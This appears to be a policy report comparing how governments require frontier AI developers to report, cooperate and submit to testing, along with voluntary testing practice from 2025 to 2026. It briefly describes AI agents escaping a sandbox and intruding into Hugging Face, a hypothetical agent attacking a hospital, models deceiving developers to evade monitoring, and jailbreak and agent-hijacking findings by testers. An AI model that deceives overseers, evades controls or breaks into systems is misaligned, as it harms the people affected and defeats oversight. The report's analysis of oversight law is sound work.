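The United States required AI developers to report to the government almost two years before the EU did, but that requirement lasted less than fifteen months. Three US states have since passed their own laws, and China, South Korea and Japan each regulate developers differently. Most of these laws require companies to publish or submit specified documents. Few require companies to answer any question an official asks, and hardly any let officials test the models.

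### The federal reporting duty of October 2023

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training the largest models or planned to. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, pointed out that Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

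Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. ESM3, a protein model that EU rules would cover only if the European Commission designated it, exceeded that threshold.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government:

- what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected that work from intruders;
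- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how it guarded them;
- how the model had performed in adversarial safety tests, and what the company had done about the results.

The order did not require a company to run any particular test or to report an incident. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, including about their safety tests. That September the Commerce Department proposed to turn these demands into a permanent system, in which companies would notify it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. This would have been fairly close to an open duty to cooperate, but the department never finalised the rule.

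President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through another order that rescinded many of Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Biden had created the duty quickly by acting without Congress, and Trump could abolish it just as quickly, without a vote in Congress or a notice period for companies. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to require the reports again.

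### California's published frameworks

California replaced part of this duty with a statute, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, and only the legislature, the courts or a conflicting federal law can undo it.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which is just above the EU's threshold, would need more than nine times as much compute to reach California's. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

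A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework covers largely the same topics as the frameworks the Seoul signatories promised in 2024, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testing and protection of the model's parameters. The company still chooses its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it must follow the version in force. If a company commits in its framework to outside tests before every release, skips them in March and deletes the commitment in April, California's Attorney General can still seek a penalty for March.

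When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets or details that endanger security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it proposes, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. This goes further than the EU's code of practice, whose model reports leave out models that the company never places on the market, but it doesn't require the developer to send the full assessment.

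### What counts as an incident in California

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Much depends on the definition, which has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or copies them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
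- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

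Under the first part, California requires a company to report the theft of its best model's parameters only if someone is hurt. The EU code requires a report within days even if no one is hurt. Without an injury, California will learn of the theft only if the company or a member of the public reports it voluntarily. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both to use its online portal.

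Only the fourth part can cover an event that harms nobody, and it has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's reasons were that the law covers only incidents with injuries or catastrophic harm and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is doubtful, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and the exception concerns tests meant to bring out deception of the developer. Even if the exception does not apply, the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In November 2026, California sued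 OpenAI over the intrusion.

Californians may learn little from the reports companies file, because the reports are exempt from public-records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The office can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

### Employees and penalties

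SB 53 also bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

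Covered employees are only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for reducing how many people qualify. An engineer who works on a model's speed and sees it copying itself would probably not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute. The engineer would have the least protection when the danger is real but the company has broken no rule.

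The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.002 percent for a company with $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. Repeated violations add up, and a public lawsuit may worry a company more than the penalty, but the penalty alone would do little to deter a large developer. It also applies only to large developers, although the duty to report incidents covers all frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $100 million in revenue could miss the reporting deadline without risking this penalty.

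SB 53 contains no general duty to cooperate. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the statute does not let it demand logs, question engineers or run the model. The Attorney General can subpoena documents under other state law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and the office may accept compliance with equivalent federal incident rules or guidance in place of its own.

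California has begun to go beyond disclosure. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight in November. These plans may eventually produce the inspection powers that SB 53 lacks.

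### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, because she thought its duties were broad and not detailed enough. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act closely follows California's SB 53 in many respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that, among other changes, the act now defines large developers by their revenue, as California does, instead of by their computing.

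New York kept its own deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A company that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline.

The other important difference is the agency responsible. California sends reports to an emergency agency with many other jobs, while New York is creating a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The department has broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use this to specify what a report must contain, or perhaps which questions a developer must answer afterwards. The law firm Davis Polk adds that the state's Attorney General will share enforcement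 and that the office may approve federal rules as an alternative for incident reports.

Under New York's RAISE Act, a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million and each later one as much as $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. People harmed by a model cannot sue under the act, and New York does not require an outside audit.

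### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

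In Illinois, the auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the company publishes, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The company may impose security and confidentiality terms on that access. If a company blacked out the results of its biological tests in a published safety report, an Illinois auditor could read them, while members of the public in California would have to trust the company's description of them.

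The audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements on frameworks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its own procedure for assessing cyber risk without judging whether the procedure was any good. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which raises the same doubts about independence that the AI Office faced when it tried to define a qualified evaluator.

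Illinois set the same two penalty levels as New York, $1 million and then $3 million, and only its Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. DWT thinks the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. DWT seems closer to right about frameworks, but the laws already differ on incident deadlines and audits.

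### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has spent a year trying to limit these laws but has not yet put anything binding in their place. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Agencies can ask a court to strike one down, but Congress would have to pass a law to override the states across the board. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach (WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

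Congress has considered several versions. A House draft in June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A draft that Senate negotiators proposed in September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

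By December the leading proposals differed greatly from the June draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None of the three, including Trahan's own revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the FRONTIER Act.

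The three bills differ most over who examines a model and when. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use such organisations, but would require developers to get government approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models may improve. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, or in July 2028 if it became law in January 2027.

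None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. No federal statute required a developer to submit a frontier model for testing or to report a safety incident to a regulator. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, but forbids agencies from requiring a licence or prior clearance (Defense One (2026)). Six developers have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

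### China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

China imposes the broadest duty to cooperate among these countries. Under Article 19 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider must cooperate when authorities inspect its service. On request, it must explain the source, amount and type of its training data, how staff labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must also supply "necessary" technical and data support. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The measures do not require authorities to make a formal request with a stated purpose, as the AI Act does.

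A company that refuses to cooperate faces penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no matching penalty, officials can issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research that the public cannot use. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of this supervision concerns political content, so inspectors may learn in detail how a model answers questions about the Communist Party without learning whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

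South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and deals with safety more directly. Under Article 32, developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, as California did. If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand documents and order the company to stop or correct the violation. It can also send officials into the company's offices to examine its records, which the Commission has no right to do under the EU's AI Act.

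The maximum fine for defying a corrective order is very small by comparison, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Suspending a service when ordered to would hurt a developer far more than the fine for refusing, so in a serious dispute compliance depends on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with measures taken by the national and local governments, which is a very open-ended duty. Article 16 directs the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice. A developer that ignored an official's letter would break the act but face no legal consequence, although Japanese companies tend to take official guidance seriously.

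No British statute obliges AI companies to cooperate with the country's state testing institute, the best known of its kind. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill in March 2025. It would create an AI Authority and require any business that develops or uses AI to let accredited outside auditors examine its systems. Bills from individual peers rarely become law without the government's support.

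### The same incident on a Monday

Suppose a large American developer discovers on the morning of Monday 4 January 2027 that one of its frontier models, working as an agent, has escaped the company's control. The agent broke into a hospital's network and switched off a drug pump, and a patient died. The developer has stopped the agent and sees no further danger. It sells the model worldwide and has signed the EU's code of practice.

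| Jurisdiction | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Thursday 7 January | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | Thursday 14 January | AI Office |
| California | Tuesday 19 January | Office of Emergency Services |
| China | No fixed day. The AI measures require reports of illegal content and of customers' illegal use | The competent authorities |
| South Korea | No fixed day. The developer submits the results of its safety work | Ministry of Science and ICT |
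| US federal law, Japan, United Kingdom | No duty under AI law | None |

Illinois also begins to require reports of serious safety incidents that month. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law largely follows California's and New York's.

Small changes to the facts could change these deadlines considerably. If the agent had left malicious code in other hospitals that could stop more pumps, California's deadline would shrink to 24 hours, and the developer would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning. If a nurse had restarted the pump in time and the patient had not been injured, the engineers would have the same fault to repair, but the developer would probably not have to report in California unless the agent had also deceived it in the way the fourth part of the definition describes.

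General cybersecurity laws can set shorter reporting deadlines than AI laws. Since November 2025, China has given most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious incident, and South Korea gives online service providers 24 hours to report an intrusion. But these duties fall mainly on the operator of the attacked network. If an AI model broke into a hospital's network, the first report might therefore come from the hospital, which might not know that the intruder was an AI model.

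Authorities also have different powers after they receive a report. California's emergency office could read it and pass it on, while the Attorney General could subpoena documents for a possible lawsuit. Korean officials could enter the developer's premises and examine its records if they suspected a breach, and Chinese inspectors could require an explanation of the algorithm if the company offered the service in China. The European Commission could demand the agent's logs and test whether the model would attack a hospital again. None of the three American state laws expressly lets officials run such a test.

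## How voluntary cooperation worked in practice, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, governments examined the most capable models mostly with the developers' consent. Some developers handed over unreleased models with the safeguards removed, while others published a safety report weeks late or not at all. Outside researchers have tried to measure how well companies kept their promises, but have had to rely largely on what the companies chose to publish.

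### Scores for the White House commitments

The most detailed audit concerns the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company shares information with governments. A company earned a point for each question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence to answer yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, partly because the commitments were vague. The whole team settled those cases.

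The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, Anthropic scored 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the rest. Membership may not have caused the difference, because some of the other signatories develop few models of their own and had less to report.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent, though half of them made no such models and generally passed by default. They did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which is too high to fit the scores it reports for individual companies.)

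The promise on information sharing firmly required companies only to take part in a forum, and the results closely match that wording. All 16 companies did so by belonging to a consortium run by the US testing institute. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government. Those two earned credit for this by signing agreements that let the US institute examine their models.

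A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a firm with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The audit can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether companies did anything they would not have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments report what they did, for instance after six months.

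### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies did no better on the Seoul commitments of 2024. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original signatories on the safety frameworks they had promised by February 2025. None scored above a B-, and six got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

The best-known dispute over the Seoul text concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes its safety tests. Anyone could use the model for free, as the campaign group PauseAI notes in its timeline. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and a 17-page version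 on 28 April. The longer version mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model in question. Google also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

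The lawmakers had a stronger case about the disclosure of government testing than about the delay in publishing results. The Seoul text sets no date for publishing test results, so the five-week wait did not clearly breach it. But signatories had also promised to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing their models. Google did not tell the public about the British institute's role until journalists asked, five months after the release. It could answer that this promise had no deadline either. Google broke no promise by giving the institute the model late, because the Bletchley statement did not commit any company to early access.

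Google's "experimental" label was a poor excuse, since the company offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users within days. Other developers have also decided for themselves which releases need a safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not published a safety report by late August.

### The grades of July 2026

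The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) a D-. The experts gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The facts the institute collected are more useful than the grades, because the institute campaigns for binding rules and the grades rest on the reviewers' judgement.

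Its most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, although the Seoul signatories had promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not keep below their own threshold, whatever their rivals did. These companies can argue that a careful developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative.

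The institute also asked what companies would tell a government. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. Google "aims" to inform authorities if one of its models poses a material risk to public safety that it has not managed to reduce. The institute found no comparable commitment from xAI or Mistral. These companies must still meet any legal reporting duties, but the answers suggest that few would report much more than the law requires unless asked.

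None of the nine companies had said publicly that independent experts had reviewed its tests for dangerous capabilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026, which includes outside audits. Stan reports that its six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have also set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews. These dates will at least make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises.

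### What government testers receive

State testing institutes can learn things about a model that no audit of published documents will reveal, but only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with the US institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, as the institute's parent body, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older agreements remain in place but have been renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

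The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By the time of these agreements, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American developer now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies named.

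The Future of Life Institute collected details of the access developers gave outside testers, both government and private, to their main models in the first half of 2026.

| Developer and model | Government testers named | Deepest access described | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK | Unreleased versions, including the model's full written reasoning | Not stated |
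| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | A version with safety filters switched off | Two to three weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | A version without safety training or filters | Not stated |

OpenAI gave the British institute far more access than an ordinary customer gets, including prototypes of its safeguards, its unpublished policy on biological content, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. With that information, testers can look for gaps in a safeguard directly instead of guessing how it works. The institute's researchers could also read Claude's written reasoning while testing the model for misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that its developer did not intend.

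Time is the clearest limitation. Three weeks is 15 working days, while the EU's code of practice suggests 20 as suitable for most tests. Testers who find something strange in the third week may have no time to investigate it. OpenAI also said that outside tests finished after its staff had begun using the model widely. A warning from the testers would have come too late to prevent harm from that early use, though it could still have protected the public.

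Developers also control much of what the public learns. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish pre-release results, and the company has the final say on what goes into its safety report. Anthropic may review and redact its testers' findings. According to OpenAI, the US and UK government institutes themselves sometimes prefer not to publish their full results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a company's report whether officials were satisfied or alarmed.

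### What testing changed

Developers' own accounts provide the best evidence that these agreements work. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. Testers could combine these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways around its biological safeguards, and some of these reports led it to change its software or retrain its filters.

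Anthropic gave a similar account the same month. Government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden questions, and the company's usual detection had missed it. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

The changes the companies made in these cases were repairs that a developer would probably want anyway, because an unsafe product is bad for business. Neither company described delaying or withholding a model at a government's request. Such a request would be a harder test of cooperation, because the developer would lose money by complying and a competitor might gain customers.

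A company may also, at any stage, decline to share a model, offer only a version that keeps its safeguards, or allow only a few days for testing. The US executive order of June 2026 on early access did not change this, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) emphasises. In August, the administration completed its framework for pre-release reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It still had not published the document in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether companies were following it.

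The US institute's independence has also come into question. Staff at the institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact with the White House could speed up the response to a dangerous finding. It could also make developers more guarded if they are in a political dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was in early 2026 after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

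### Who received Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers, and it could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws before attackers could use them.

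European authorities could mostly only ask questions. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was in talks with Anthropic but could not test the model. By 17 April the European Commission had received some information. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Anthropic had signed the code of practice, so it had to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*).

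Regnier was right about the code, but this did not entitle the Commission to use the model, which Anthropic had not placed on the EU market. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* considers it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but used to attack computers there. Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

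The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to its model, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to a new model of its own and cybersecurity briefings from its engineers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety," said George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments. The Commission welcomed the offer.

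OpenAI's offer was useful to the EU and gave OpenAI good publicity at a competitor's expense, but it was no substitute for Mythos. Officials who test one company's model can learn what such systems can generally do, but not which flaws a different model has found in a particular power company's software.

In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic in person for access to its Mythos model (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Anthropic was not entirely free to agree because US officials had recently blocked wider distribution on security grounds (TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*). Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU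 Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). EU bodies had waited almost eight weeks for an offer.

It is unclear whether ENISA ever used the model. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying on 1 June that "the conditions are still being agreed". Later that month Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export-control rules. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had to wait its turn to see threats to its own infrastructure, and that Washington could block access overnight.

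### Whether Anthropic should have decided

Anthropic had good reasons to start with a small group, because each additional user increases the risk that such a model will be stolen or misused. Europeans also benefited without having access themselves. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects hospitals in Lyon as well as in Chicago.

But that argument covers only software that members of the group make or examine. A European manufacturer of railway controls would depend on a member having examined its product. ENISA could not check for itself, and nobody in Europe had a right to appeal Anthropic's decision. A public authority choosing between claimants would normally have to publish its criteria and give reasons.

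The Commission has since begun to write such criteria. In July its executive vice-president for technology announced a "European Blueprint for structured access" to help developers decide who should receive advanced models and on what terms (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She also promised a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. The EU will need specialists to use whatever access it obtains. Its AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The chairs of the code of practice had asked for 100 in that unit.

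### Project Glasswing and the slow work of repair

Project Glasswing is the largest recent example of collaboration across sectors on AI risk. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which make or host much of the world's software, as well as the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. In early June Anthropic extended the programme to 150 more companies in 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

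Participants receive access to the model and use it to examine their own software and widely used open-source code. When they find a flaw, they normally tell the program's maintainers privately, so that they can fix it before attackers learn about it. This secrecy is standard practice in computer security, but it leaves authorities outside the project poorly informed. By early June, the EU had made only limited progress in obtaining details of the vulnerabilities.

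The project has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them repaired. Mythos had discovered more than 10,000 serious ones by the start of June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine, relayed a count by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the firm counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, which means that only about 4 percent had a recorded fix:

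217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 0.04

The true share may be higher, since maintainers can repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. Even so, the gap shows a limit of sharing information about danger. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs and cannot check thousands of reports as quickly as a model can produce them. Each unrepaired flaw also becomes more dangerous once other developers have models that can find it. Anthropic can offer maintainers money or tools but has no authority over them, and regulators could not solve this problem through access to Mythos alone.

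### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when (Anthropic, 2026). They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and withheld the technical details.

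The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the US government called for a faster move to those standards. Both companies brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the administration coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets.

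This is probably the clearest case of companies following the Seoul text by sharing with their home governments what they could not safely publish. No American AI law clearly required them to do so. The AI Act would not have led to the same warning, because the models were unreleased and a mathematical discovery is not a serious incident. Early notice gave officials time to prepare advice before attackers knew there was anything to look for.

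Other governments depended on the US government to pass the warning on. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding after a US briefing. The United States routinely shares secrets with Britain, a close ally, but a country without such ties could have the same vulnerable systems and hear much later. Such a delay would matter because two companies made the discovery independently within months of each other, so a third developer, perhaps one with no interest in warning anybody, could soon make it too.

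## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the duty to report incidents

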